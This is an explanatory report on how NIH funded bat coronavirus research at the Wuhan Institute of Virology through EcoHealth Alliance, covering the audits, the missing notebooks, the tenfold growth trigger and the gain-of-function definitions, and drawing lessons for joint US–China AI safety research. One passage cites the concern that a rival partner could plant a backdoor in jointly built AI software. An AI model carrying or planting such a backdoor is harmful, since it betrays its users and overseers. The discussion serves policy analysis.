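# The Wuhan coronavirus research funding controversy and its lessons for joint US–China AI safety research

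## Background: the grant, the institutions and the terms

The Wuhan research funding controversy concerns US government money that paid for studies of bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a state laboratory in the Chinese city where COVID-19 first appeared. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, which passed part of the money on to the Wuhan laboratory. The aim was to learn which animal viruses might start the next pandemic. After the COVID-19 pandemic began, members of Congress, journalists and auditors reviewed the grant to find out whether some of the experiments had been too dangerous to fund, whether EcoHealth had told NIH about the results in time, and why neither NIH nor EcoHealth could obtain the laboratory's notebooks.

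Nobody has established where the virus came from. The news site The Intercept reported in January 2023 that, according to NIH and prominent scientists, the most disputed experiments under the grant could not have caused the pandemic, because the viruses in them were genetically too distant from the one that did. Even so, EcoHealth lost its federal funding, a former government adviser pleaded guilty to a crime over hidden records, and the White House moved to ban funding for a class of experiments.

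The affair is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some American researchers and officials want to work with China on AI safety, which is research aimed at keeping AI systems from causing serious harm. Their argument resembles the old argument for studying viruses in China. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank RAND, argues that engagement with China is especially important because the risks cross borders and China builds some of the most advanced systems. In May 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open a government dialogue on AI. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that experts from both sides use the dialogue to exchange testing protocols and other ways of assessing a model before its release. Such work is part of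 AI evaluation, which uses structured tests to measure what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards work.

An American institution that joined a US–China AI safety project would be in roughly the same position as EcoHealth in 2014. It would be working with a partner in a rival state on a problem both countries share, and the knowledge it produced might also do harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) sets out what worries governments about such research. It might advance AI capabilities in general or help a rival catch up. It might also expose sensitive information or give a hostile partner a chance to cause harm, for example by planting a backdoor in jointly built software.

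Critics have made a related charge against AI research. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) criticised MIT, Stanford, Oxford and other universities for collaborating with Chinese AI laboratories tied to state surveillance, in research that repeatedly acknowledged US and British government funding. But concern about Wuhan does not always lead people to oppose talks with China. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former Republican leader on the New York City Council, likened AI development as a whole to risky virus research and urged Trump to explore an agreement with Xi.

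### The institutions

The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres, funded the bat coronavirus work. Anthony Fauci directed NIAID until 2022. It awarded about $3.9 billion in research grants in fiscal year 2021, according to *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department. The grant was tiny by comparison, bringing EcoHealth $666,442 in its first year.

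EcoHealth described its mission as preventing outbreaks of new diseases and protecting ecosystems. Its staff included wildlife veterinarians, epidemiologists and modellers, and it relied on government contracts, grants and private contributions. Its president, Peter Daszak, was also the grant's principal investigator, the scientist who leads the work and is accountable to the funder for it. The Intercept (2022) reported that the organisation had received more than $118 million from US agencies by 2022, and that Daszak distributed much of it to laboratories around the world, including in Wuhan.

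In an application to NIH, EcoHealth said that the Wuhan Institute of Virology was China's premier institute for virus research and had an accredited laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. Daszak had worked with Shi Zhengli, a virologist at the institute, since 2005, nine years before NIH made the award. Wuhan University, a separate institution, also took part through its School of Public Health.

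### What the grant was for

Grant R01AI110964 and its public NIH summary are both titled "Understanding the Risk of Bat Coronavirus Emergence". The summary begins by observing that most new human viruses come from wildlife. SARS, a coronavirus disease, had emerged in China in 2002, and a related disease, MERS, was spreading in the Middle East when EcoHealth applied for the grant. Bats appeared to be the natural hosts of these viruses, and scientists had found hundreds of new bat coronaviruses in two decades. Across Asia, people hunt, trade, butcher and eat bats and other wild animals, which gives the viruses frequent chances to infect people. Detecting the next virus to cross over therefore required studying the places where people and animals meet.

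EcoHealth proposed to do this in three parts. Researchers would measure how much contact people in China had with bats and other wildlife, and screen the people and bats for coronaviruses. They would build mathematical models to predict which viruses could move into which species. Finally, they would test those predictions in the laboratory.

The scientists who reviewed the application for NIH, most of them from outside the government, accepted the case for going to China. They noted that the project would study a critical group of animals, at high-risk sites, in a country where new diseases were likely to emerge. They judged the research significant given SARS and MERS, though they also had some concerns. The restriction that NIAID wrote into the first award barred EcoHealth from starting research on human subjects until it had met NIH's requirements for their protection.

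China had the bats, as well as the laboratories and staff to handle samples from the field. *Federal Research* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, describes how the partners divided the work. Wuhan University questioned and took samples from people who had heavy exposure to bats. The Wuhan institute screened those samples, analysed others from bats, and carried out the experiments on how viruses pass from bats to humans. Both subprojects led to publications. An American team without Chinese partners would have struggled to do the same work, which required access to the sites, the people living near them and a nearby laboratory.

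The geographic argument for working in China is much stronger for the fieldwork than for the modelling or the laboratory work. Mathematical models can run anywhere. Laboratory tests depend more on a suitable laboratory than on being near the bats, although it was convenient that the samples and the people who knew them best were already in Wuhan. The later safety dispute was about the laboratory work, for which the argument was weakest.

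### How the money reached Wuhan

NIH funded the Wuhan institute indirectly, through a grant to EcoHealth. EcoHealth passed part of that grant to the institute, as a subaward, to do some of the work. Federal rules call a recipient in EcoHealth's position a pass-through entity and require it to monitor the institution it pays. The funding agency has no direct relationship with that institution. The HHS auditors concluded that neither EcoHealth nor NIH monitored the work effectively.

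NIH awarded $3,748,715 under the grant from fiscal year 2014 through fiscal year 2021, and EcoHealth had spent $3,376,503 of it by July 2021. The Wuhan institute received $598,611 for the five years from June 2014 to May 2019, which is about $120,000 a year, or roughly a fifth of what NIH awarded for the same period. Wuhan University received another $201,221. NIH records also list a 2023 award of $576,290, which is not in the audit's total. The agency made that award when it revived the grant without the Wuhan institute.

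The Wuhan institute received a larger American sum, $815,109, through PREDICT, a US Agency for International Development (USAID) programme that searched for dangerous animal viruses before they could spread among people. USAID paid the University of California, Davis, which paid EcoHealth, which paid the institute. GAO puts the institute's total US government funding from 2014 to 2021 at $1,413,720.

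| Funder | Route to the Wuhan institute | Period | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | EcoHealth Alliance | June 2014 – May 2019 | $598,611 |
| USAID | University of California, Davis, then EcoHealth Alliance | October 2014 – September 2019 | $815,109 |
| NIH | University of California, Irvine | August 2019 – May 2020 | $0 |

The Irvine project concerned tools for tracing nerve circuits and had nothing to do with coronaviruses. In May 2020 NIH told the university to suspend the subaward, citing biosafety concerns about the Wuhan institute. Irvine paid the institute nothing, even for the months of work it had already done.

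Public arguments about the affair use both totals, and only the higher one includes USAID money. Even the higher figure may be too low. US rules require grant recipients to report subawards above $30,000 (formerly $25,000), but they do not require reports on money that a subrecipient passes on to others. The USAID payments reached Wuhan through a subrecipient in this way. GAO learned of them by interviewing EcoHealth, because they did not appear in the government's spending databases.

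### Dual use and gain-of-function

Dual-use research is meant to do good, but its results or methods could also cause serious harm. A study of which bat viruses can infect humans helps vaccine developers prepare, but someone malicious could also use it to choose which viruses to focus on. Bucknall and colleagues give reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example from AI safety. In this training method, people's judgements of a model's answers steer its later behaviour. The method can make a model safer, but it also makes the model perform better, which a rival may want for other reasons.

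Gain-of-function research, in the broad sense, means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless. Biologists routinely alter bacteria to produce medicines, for example. The controversy is about the narrower set of experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible (better at spreading) or more virulent (more harmful to those it infects). People who argue about whether the US "funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan" often use different definitions of the term.

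Government policy used the narrow sense and changed while the grant was running. In October 2014, less than five months after the award, the White House paused new funding for projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent, or more transmissible through the airways, in mammals. In December 2017 HHS adopted the P3CO framework, a set of rules for reviewing research proposals before the department funds them, which allowed the pause to end. The rules apply to work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (ePPPs), the government's term for pathogens that could cause a pandemic and that someone has made more transmissible or more virulent.

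NIAID checked the EcoHealth grant against the pause and later against the framework, and decided both times that the work was not covered. The Republican majority on a House of Representatives panel disagreed. It found that Daszak had funded dangerous gain-of-function research in Wuhan without sufficient oversight, according to the House Oversight Committee's May 2024 announcement, *New Select Subcommittee Report Recommends EcoHealth Alliance President Debarred and Criminally Investigated*.

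Behind the dispute over labels is a harder question about whether the research is worth the risk. NIH accepted that research on enhanced pathogens is inherently dangerous and needs strict oversight, but it also held that not doing the research, and being unprepared for the next pandemic, carries a high risk. Someone who doubts that such experiments do much to prepare anyone for a pandemic will find even a small chance of an accident unacceptable.

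### Timeline

NIH awarded the grant in May 2014 and renewed it for five years in July 2019. It terminated the grant in April 2020, reinstated it that July but suspended it at once, and ended the Wuhan institute's part in August 2022. HHS published its audit in January 2023, and NIH resumed the grant that April. HHS debarred the Wuhan institute in September 2023, and EcoHealth and Daszak in January 2025, formally banning them from receiving federal funds for a set period. The Washington Examiner noted that the White House issued an order in 2025 against funding gain-of-function research and a further ban in July 2026. In August 2026 David Morens, a former senior adviser at NIAID, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the government in a plot to conceal records about coronavirus research, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research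 records* (2026).

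## How oversight worked through an intermediary, and where it failed

NIH funded and supervised EcoHealth, which funded and supervised the laboratory. Nobody at NIH was responsible for checking directly what the scientists in Wuhan were doing.

NIH relies on grantees to oversee their partners because its own staff cannot supervise every laboratory it funds. In fiscal year 2021, it awarded more than $32 billion in outside research grants. The grantee also usually knows the partner and the science far better than an NIH official does. But the arrangement works only if the grantee can see what its partner is doing and NIH reads what the grantee sends.

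### Who had to check on whom

HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025), which sets out the department's grounds for debarring EcoHealth, explains the grant's terms. EcoHealth was responsible to NIH for the whole project, including the work it paid others to do. It had to play a substantive part in the research and could not simply pass money on. The grant's conditions, including US biosafety standards, also applied to the Wuhan institute.

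Federal rules required EcoHealth to judge how likely a subrecipient was to break those conditions, to read its financial and performance reports, and to make sure it fixed any problems. EcoHealth could also inspect the work on site if the risk seemed to justify it. It adopted a written policy for these duties in February 2017, more than two and a half years after the Wuhan subaward began. Under its checklist, every foreign organisation counted as medium or high risk, depending on the stability of the country's government and financial system. Those criteria are a poor guide to whether a stable government will let one of its laboratories hand over records in a crisis, though they may help predict whether money will go missing.

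EcoHealth's staff kept in touch with the laboratory, so the later problems did not come from a lack of contact. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted at least 20 in-person meetings between June 2014 and December 2019, some of them at the institute, and at least one trip to Wuhan every year. The staff also described frequent calls and emails up to April 2020.

NIH's rules allowed site visits, but in practice the agency relied mainly on reports from the grantee, EcoHealth, and correspondence with it. NIH staff had to review EcoHealth's progress at least once a year and record any problems. NIH therefore learned of an experiment only after the scientists in Wuhan had told EcoHealth about it and EcoHealth had written it up.

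Reporting was slow even when everyone kept to the schedule. The fifth year of the grant began in June 2018, and EcoHealth's report on it was due at the end of September 2019, so NIH might read about an experiment some 16 months after it took place. NIAID had also required an immediate report if a virus grew more than ten times as much as the original strain, but that too depended on EcoHealth passing on the result.

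### What the auditors examined

From June 2021 to August 2022, the inspector general's auditors examined three NIH awards to EcoHealth worth about $8.0 million, of which EcoHealth had passed $1.8 million to eight subrecipients. One award was the bat coronavirus grant. The other two paid for research on new viruses in Southeast Asia and on Nipah virus, which bats carry, in Bangladesh. The auditors interviewed officials at NIH and EcoHealth, read their correspondence and the subaward agreements, and checked whether 150 transactions, worth $2,578,567, followed federal spending rules.

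They did not assess the experiments or judge whether NIAID was right to decide that the work fell outside the government's rules on dangerous research. They considered that a scientific question beyond their expertise. Their report is good evidence of who told whom what, and when, but it doesn't support either side of the argument over laboratory safety.

### The late report

The most serious lapse concerned the Year 5 progress report, which covered June 2018 to May 2019. EcoHealth started a draft in NIH's online system in July 2019. The report was due by the end of that September, but EcoHealth did not submit it until 3 August 2021. HHS policy required NIH staff to follow up on a late report within 30 days, but the auditors found no reminder before 23 July 2021.

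When NIH staff finally read the report, they concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded the tenfold limit and that EcoHealth should have told NIAID immediately. EcoHealth disagreed, and its reasons later made the laboratory's notebooks important.

EcoHealth blamed the delay on NIH's system. NIH had renewed the grant on 24 July 2019, and EcoHealth said the website then locked its staff out of the old report. It said NIH did not answer their questions or return their calls, and that they took the renewal as a sign that all was in order. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had contacted NIH about the report that month, but found no record that EcoHealth had mentioned trouble with the website.

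Even if EcoHealth is right about the website, NIH let nearly 22 months pass after the deadline before it asked for the report. During that time it ended the grant, restored it, suspended it and wrote to EcoHealth repeatedly with questions about Wuhan. The missing report covered the fifth year of the grant and described the laboratory's most recent work under it. NIH also lost the chance to check that report before renewing the grant, because it committed to five more years of research two months before the report was due.

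### Missing subawards and disallowed costs

Outsiders had little chance of tracing the money. US law requires grantees to enter larger subawards in a public register, but EcoHealth broke this rule for at least five years, entering none until NIH told it to in July 2020. Its financial statements for the four years to June 2019 also did not give the proper subaward amounts. EcoHealth said its accountants had advised it to leave the information out, but the auditors replied that this advice was contrary to federal rules.

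The auditors thought NIH should have noticed the gap by 2016, when it approved the third year of funding. NIH knew the Wuhan institute was involved, because the first award notice named it as a participant. The empty register therefore hindered public scrutiny more than it limited what NIH knew. When the grant became controversial in 2020, anyone who had searched the register for EcoHealth's subawards would have found nothing, which made it harder to argue that the project had been open all along.

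EcoHealth's paperwork with its partners was also poor. All 11 subaward agreements that the auditors tested lacked required details, such as the identification number of the federal grant that funded them. EcoHealth attributed many of these omissions to staff reusing an old template.

The auditors disallowed $89,171 of spending. About half, $44,440, was for salaries above NIH's cap, staff bonuses, and the related benefits and overheads. Another $18,592 was for tuition fees for an employee's doctorate at a London university. The Wuhan institute accounted for $15,089, because it charged overheads at 11 per cent instead of the permitted 8 and billed twice for one set of laboratory studies.

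EcoHealth repaid the full sum, though it disputed several items and said that NIH owed it $126,391 in unclaimed costs. It also claimed 99 per cent compliance with the rules, since $89,171 was about 1 per cent of its awards. That overstates its compliance, because the auditors tested transactions worth only about a third of the awards, and $89,171 is closer to 3.5 per cent of those. They did not pick the transactions at random, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for the rest of the money. Most of the errors look like ordinary bookkeeping mistakes and have little bearing on whether anyone was supervising the laboratory properly.

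### The laboratory notebooks

Access to the laboratory's records was a harder problem, because here the rules were clear and it made no difference.

Federal regulations give the funding agency, its inspector general and the pass-through entity a right to see any records relevant to a grant. Michael Lauer, the NIH deputy director for outside research, reminded EcoHealth of this in a letter of 23 July 2021, which The Intercept's *Michael Lauer NIH-Ecohealth Alliance* (2022) reproduces. Lauer wrote that the right extended to subrecipients' records and that grantees accept such terms when they draw on the grant money.

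It is less clear whether EcoHealth had written the same right into its own contracts. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported that EcoHealth's subaward agreements allowed it to examine and audit a subrecipient's records. But NIH (2022) told EcoHealth in a letter that January that its agreements lacked both the required clause on access to records and procedures for directing and monitoring the research. That letter mainly concerned the grants for Southeast Asia and Bangladesh, which may explain part of the difference. Better drafting would probably not have helped in Wuhan, because the institute was a Chinese state laboratory and neither EcoHealth nor NIH had a practical way to make it obey an American regulation.

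For several years, nobody had to test this system of oversight through an intermediary. The auditors found that the institute cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring until the COVID-19 outbreak and then stopped. NIH made all its main demands after that, according to the letters described by HHS, the inspector general and GAO.

| NIH's letter | What NIH wanted | EcoHealth's response |
|---|---|---|
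| 8 July 2020 | An outside inspection of the Wuhan laboratory and its records; a sample of the COVID-19 virus that the institute had sequenced | In April 2021, called some of the conditions "effectively impossible" to meet |
| 23 October 2020 | The same materials and inspection, plus subaward agreements, risk assessments and biosafety reports | Answered in the same April 2021 letter |
| 23 July 2021 | The institute's spending records; safety, monitoring and financial reports; the overdue Year 5 report | Submitted the Year 5 report on 3 August |
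| 20 October 2021 | Proof that an animal care committee had approved the fieldwork with bats; all unpublished data | On 26 October, disputed NIH's reading of the Year 5 experiment |
| 5 November 2021 | Original notebook entries and electronic files behind two figures in the progress reports | On 18 November, said that it had no copies and had forwarded the letter to Wuhan |
| 6 January 2022 | The notebooks and files again | On 21 January, said that it had forwarded this letter too and had heard nothing |

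The outside inspectors were to pay particular attention to whether the institute's staff possessed the COVID-19 virus before December 2019. EcoHealth objected that the virus sample had nothing to do with the research it had funded, and that its scientists had not helped sequence the virus. The objection was fair, because NIH was using a grant for studying bat viruses to investigate the origin of a pandemic, and EcoHealth, a New York nonprofit, had no power to open a Chinese state laboratory to inspectors.

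NIH had a much better claim to the notebooks, which recorded experiments it had paid for. It wanted them to determine whether the experiment in EcoHealth's Year 5 report was the same one described in its Year 4 report, in April 2018. EcoHealth maintained that it was, which would mean NIH had had the main result for more than three years without commenting on it. According to HHS, NIH's experts compared the figures and the text and thought it more likely than not that the experiments were different. GAO read both reports and could not tell. Dated notebook pages would probably have resolved the matter quickly.

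EcoHealth was responsible for the research, but after at least 20 meetings and five years of payments it had no copies of those pages, the original records behind results it had reported to NIH. NIH did not ask for them until November 2021, nearly two years after the outbreak began.

EcoHealth told the auditors it was misleading to say simply that it had failed to obtain the documents. NIH had told it to stop paying the institute 18 months before asking for the notebooks. Since then, it said, tension between the two governments had "effectively shut down communications" between its staff and the scientists in Wuhan. The auditors acknowledged that the outbreak had affected the institute's cooperation, but said EcoHealth still had a duty to secure access.

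EcoHealth's account convincingly explains why the institute went silent, but it is a weaker excuse for not having collected copies of the notebooks in the years when EcoHealth staff were visiting Wuhan. NIH also gave up the only incentive it had to offer by stopping the money before it asked for the notebooks. Continued payments might not have helped much, though, because the subaward was small compared with the political damage to a Chinese state laboratory of giving its notebooks to the US government during a dispute about the origin of the pandemic.

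A contractual right of this kind protects the funder only as far as the partner and its government will honour it under stress. Before the pandemic, the institute was willing to cooperate and NIH had little reason to insist on seeing raw data. The pandemic gave NIH a strong reason to insist and the Chinese side a strong reason to refuse. The HHS Office of Inspector General did not report any order from Beijing to withhold the notebooks, but it described the institute's conduct as consistent with China's wider response to the international community after the outbreak. It also warned that in some countries politics may impede cooperation and limit a grantee's ability to monitor its partner.

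This is why EcoHealth's good relations with the laboratory were such weak protection. The partnership's record showed only how the institute behaved when it had nothing to lose by cooperating. In 2018, that record consisted of regular meetings, returned calls and published papers, and gave no reason to expect trouble over documents.

### The end of the subaward and the debarment

NIH ended the Wuhan subaward on 19 August 2022, citing a material breach of the grant's terms that no additional conditions could remedy. The missing records were among its reasons. HHS began its own review the following month, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). In January 2023 the inspector general's auditors recommended that NIH consider referring the institute for debarment, and NIH agreed. HHS suspended the institute on 17 July 2023 and debarred it on 19 September.

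In a memo explaining the suspension, HHS also concluded that the institute had likely violated NIH's biosafety rules (Pezenik, 2023, *US halts funding access to Wuhan lab at heart of COVID-19 origins*). HHS reached that view without the notebooks, so the finding rests on less evidence than such a serious charge deserves. HHS gave the institute a chance to explain itself, but the institute ignored the inquiries (The Washington Times, 2023).

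The debarment lasts ten years, rather than the standard three. The Washington Examiner's *HHS pulls all federal funding from Wuhan Institute of Virology* reports that HHS treated its inability to communicate with the institute's officials as an aggravating factor. The penalty took away very little, because the institute had received no NIH money since July 2020, according to an HHS statement in Reuters' *US suspends federal funding to Wuhan lab over non-compliance*. A ban on future grants may deter laboratories that still depend on American money, but it had little force against an institute that had already lost that money and had stronger reasons to stay silent.

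### What GAO found and recommended

GAO traced how much US government money the Wuhan institute, Wuhan University and China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences received from 2014 to 2021. It found only one direct award, a grant under which NIH paid Wuhan University $200,000 to study a herpesvirus that causes a form of cancer. The rest, more than $2 million, went through five subawards, and two others ended before any money was paid. Most of the subaward money went to the Wuhan institute, while the academy received $514,129 and Wuhan University $240,496.

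The academy's share shows how a payment can escape notice even when the grantee files the right forms. It came from an NIH grant to Duke University for research on swine influenza, and the register listed the recipient as the Beijing Institute of Microbiology and Epidemiology. GAO had to check addresses and other sources to confirm that the institute was part of the academy. Duke's export control office had reviewed the subaward and let it proceed, partly because the institute was not on any US restricted list at the time. The Commerce Department put the academy and 11 of its units on such a list in December 2021, more than two years after the work ended. A single check at the start of a project does not protect a grantee if the government's view of a partner later changes.

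NIH had a similar gap in its dealings with the State Department. Before NIH funds significant scientific work abroad, it must ask the State Department whether the project could harm US foreign policy. If the department doesn't respond within 14 days, the request is approved automatically, except for projects in China and India, which the department must review. NIH can overrule the department's advice. But this review takes place before an award. When the Wuhan institute stopped answering, NIH officials did not ask the State Department for help, and they told GAO that they had no formal process for doing so.

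By then the inspector general had already recommended closer monitoring of grantees with foreign partners. NIH broadly agreed, but in March 2023 it had no timetable and thought it might need approval from the White House budget office to impose new requirements. GAO considered that too slow and recommended that HHS make sure NIH promptly assesses what it can change within its own procedures, and makes those changes where appropriate. Its examples included special conditions on more grants, stricter vetting, and diplomatic help when a foreign partner stops cooperating. It also pointed to USAID's mission for the West Bank and Gaza, which must complete any required vetting of a recipient before a subaward goes ahead. HHS accepted the recommendation.

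NIH had meanwhile tightened its terms for EcoHealth. In August 2022 it said that any revised version of the bat coronavirus grant would require inspections of subrecipients' sites every six months, and progress reports twice a year instead of once. In April 2023 it began requiring EcoHealth to get its approval for subaward agreements, and stopped letting EcoHealth draw grant money in advance without restriction. With more frequent reports, NIH should notice a missing one sooner, and control over payments gives it some leverage over a partner that still wants the money. But inspectors still need the partner's permission to enter its sites.

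The State Department could have put the request for grant records to the Chinese government, which ran the laboratory. EcoHealth could only forward NIH's letters to scientists who may not have been free to answer them. Diplomacy might also have failed. The inspector general's auditors cited a judgement by the US National Intelligence Council that China had probably impeded investigations into the origins of COVID-19, and Beijing may have seen no reason to make an exception for grant records.

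## Deciding which experiments were too dangerous to fund

The Wuhan experiments continued after 2016 because NIAID ruled that they fell outside a government freeze on risky virus research. To decide this, NIAID had to predict what the experiments would produce, and it relied on documents that EcoHealth had written. People still disagree about whether the ruling was right, partly because the government has kept changing its definition of dangerous research.

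| Rule | Research it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, October 2014 | New projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more virulent, or more transmissible through the airways, in mammals | The funding agency |
| P3CO framework, December 2017 | Projects reasonably expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen | The funding agency, after an HHS review of any project it refers |
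| Policy of May 2024 | Dual-use research of concern, and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | Research institutions and funding agencies |
| Executive order, May 2025 | Work on any disease agent or toxin that seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society | Agency heads, under White House guidance |
| Policy of July 2026 | Nearly the same seven outcomes, including work with a substantial risk of achieving one | The funding agency, after a single government-wide body reviews borderline projects |

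### The 2014 pause and the 2016 ruling

According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), concern about this research grew after scientists published two experiments in 2012 that had made a dangerous bird flu transmissible between mammals. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory. A month later, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of live smallpox virus in a cold room.

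The White House announced the pause that October and asked scientists already doing such work to halt voluntarily. Agencies could still fund tests on natural viruses unless the tests were likely to make the viruses more transmissible or virulent.

NIAID did not question EcoHealth about the pause until 19 months after it began. EcoHealth had filed its second annual progress report on 13 May 2016, and NIAID staff thought that some of the work in it might count as gain-of-function research. On 28 May they wrote to ask EcoHealth to determine whether its own research was subject to the pause and to reply within 15 days.

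EcoHealth replied on 8 June that the experiments on engineered MERS-related viruses were meant to show how MERS might have originated in bats, and were very unlikely to produce anything that could cause disease. As a safeguard, it proposed to immediately stop work on any engineered virus that grew faster than a set limit or grew more efficiently in human airway cells. It would also tell NIAID and help decide what to do next.

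On 7 July NIAID accepted this account. It ruled that the work was not reasonably likely to make the viruses more virulent or more transmissible in mammals, so the pause did not apply. It made EcoHealth's offer a condition, covering viruses related to SARS as well as MERS, but kept only the growth limit. The condition, which HHS reproduces in its debarment memorandum, does not mention human airway cells, even though growth in human cells was the part of EcoHealth's offer most directly related to the danger to people.

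### The tenfold trigger

The condition was a reporting trigger that NIAID set in advance. EcoHealth had to stop and notify NIAID if an engineered virus grew more than one log (a factor of ten) above the parent strain, the virus from which the scientists had built it. If the parent strain reached a million virus particles in a sample, an engineered virus that reached more than ten million under the same conditions would exceed the limit.

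NIH told the HHS Office of Inspector General that a one-log (tenfold) increase in viral growth had served before as a signal for a second review, in which officials consider whether to change a project's aims or add safety measures. Crossing the limit therefore did not prove that a virus was dangerous. Growth is also only a rough guide to risk, because a virus can multiply quickly in a laboratory without spreading well between people, and one that does spread well may not multiply ten times faster than its parent. But a numerical limit has the advantage that the funder and the grantee can both check whether a virus has crossed it, if they have the data.

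NIAID did not keep the condition consistent. In 2016 the grant's terms required EcoHealth to stop all experiments with a virus that crossed the limit and to send the data to NIAID and the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The May 2017 terms left the condition out, which HHS describes as an oversight. NIAID restored it in June 2018 in a different form. EcoHealth now had to notify NIAID "immediately" of growth more than one log above natural strains, and further work on the virus might need a department-level review, but the terms no longer explicitly ordered EcoHealth to stop. The baseline also changed from the parent strain to natural strains, which could change whether a given virus crossed the limit.

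NIAID dropped the condition when it renewed the grant in 2019, because it judged that the newly proposed work, on more distantly related animal viruses, fell outside the P3CO framework.

### The P3CO framework

The framework that replaced the pause was no longer limited to three viruses, but its criteria were strict. A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Pathogens found in nature didn't count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

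Under the framework, HHS reviewed only the research that the funding agency referred to it. At NIAID, programme staff screened proposals and progress reports and sent doubtful cases to an internal committee, which could pass them on to HHS. A group of experts there assessed the risks and benefits against eight criteria and made a recommendation, but NIAID still made the funding decision.

NIAID reviewed the bat coronavirus grant again under these rules in July 2018 and again concluded that they did not apply. There is a reasonable argument for that reading, because the framework required both high transmissibility and high virulence, and a bat virus that grows faster in the laboratory may still be a long way from spreading uncontrollably among people. But under NIAID's own procedure, staff were supposed to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to send a project to the committee.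 The inspector general's auditors recommended that NIH check whether staff were following this rule, but did not say that staff had broken it.

GAO found a more basic weakness in the framework, which covered research "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced pathogen. HHS had never explained how likely that outcome had to be, so one official might refer a project with a 5 per cent chance while another might wait for better than even odds. GAO recommended in January 2023 that HHS set a standard. HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026).

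### Did the Year 5 experiment cross the line?

In one place in the debarment memorandum, HHS writes that the Year 5 experiment had "possibly" exceeded the tenfold limit, which is slightly more cautious than NIH's conclusion.

EcoHealth said that it had already described the experiment in its Year 4 report and that NIH had misread the results. It said it had emailed NIH a copy of that report and asked for a meeting to discuss it. It also argued that its grant terms did not use the phrase "immediately notify" and gave no deadline.

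The argument about wording is only partly right. The 2016 version of the condition did not contain the word "immediately", but the June 2018 version, which applied to Year 5, did. EcoHealth was right that there was no deadline, and the HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that NIH had ever explained how, or how soon, to give immediate notice. Its auditors agreed with NIH that an annual progress report does not count as immediate notice, but recommended that NIH define the term. NIH promised to do so within 90 days of the audit.

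EcoHealth's claim about Year 4 only partly helps its case, because even if the experiments were the same, the result reached NIH in a routine report, without the separate warning that the trigger was meant to provide. NIAID also failed that year, by leaving the condition out of the grant's terms. HHS maintains that the condition still applied, and the July 2016 letter did cover viruses made under the grant and named no end date. Even so, a funder that treats a safety condition as essential should not leave it out of the grant's terms for a year.

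The auditors took no position on the science, but both parties on the House subcommittee that investigated the pandemic did, in final reports that HHS cites. The Republicans concluded that the Year 5 experiment had exceeded the limit. The Democrats, who criticised much of the investigation as partisan, found that growth in both years had "arguably" exceeded it and that EcoHealth had not adequately monitored growth in the Wuhan experiments. Although the parties' agreement is not a scientific finding, it is some evidence against EcoHealth, since the Democrats had little political reason to side with the Republicans.

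NIH told the auditors that it does not believe either experiment is associated with SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, or with the pandemic. That view covers only the experiments in EcoHealth's two reports, not any other work at the institute. Someone can therefore believe that EcoHealth broke its grant terms without believing that the grant caused the pandemic.

### Was it gain-of-function research?

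The Wuhan work almost certainly counts as gain-of-function research in the broad sense, because the scientists altered viruses to see how the changes affected them. But meeting that broad definition is little indication of danger. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, regards the experiments that raise safety concerns as "an extremely small subset" of the field, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

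Officials needed a narrower term for the work that worried them. In 2016 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, proposed "gain-of-function research of concern" for experiments that might create pathogens able to cause a human pandemic. GAO's 2026 report uses the same phrase but defines it much more broadly, as research that changes a microorganism's traits in a way that could increase the risk of human illness or death. The HHS Office of Inspector General treated "gain-of-function" and "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" as interchangeable in its audit.

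Defenders who deny that NIH funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan and critics who say it did can therefore both be right, because they define the term differently. The defenders mean research covered by the pause or the framework, while the critics mean research that gave viruses new properties. This ambiguity later became central to the dispute over Anthony Fauci's testimony to Congress.

Settling on a definition would not end the disagreement, because the two sides also judge the work at different times. The pause and the framework applied to experiments based on what scientists could reasonably expect before the work began, while critics often point to what it produced. A prediction may have been reasonable even if the result was unexpected, but the funder should still review the work again before more goes ahead, which was the purpose of the tenfold trigger.

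The critics' best argument is that NIAID was worried enough about fast-growing viruses to write a condition about them, yet ruled that more dangerous viruses could not reasonably be expected. The two positions are compatible if NIAID thought the chance was small but worth guarding against. But the government had never said how small a chance was acceptable, so outsiders could not tell whether NIAID's ruling was careful or just convenient.

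### Why the funder and the grantee were poor judges

In 2016 neither EcoHealth nor NIAID had anything to gain from finding that the pause applied. EcoHealth would have lost money for the experiments. NIAID would have had to freeze part of a project it had chosen and explain why it had taken 19 months to ask. The people whom a mistake might have harmed, in Wuhan and elsewhere, had no part in the exchange.

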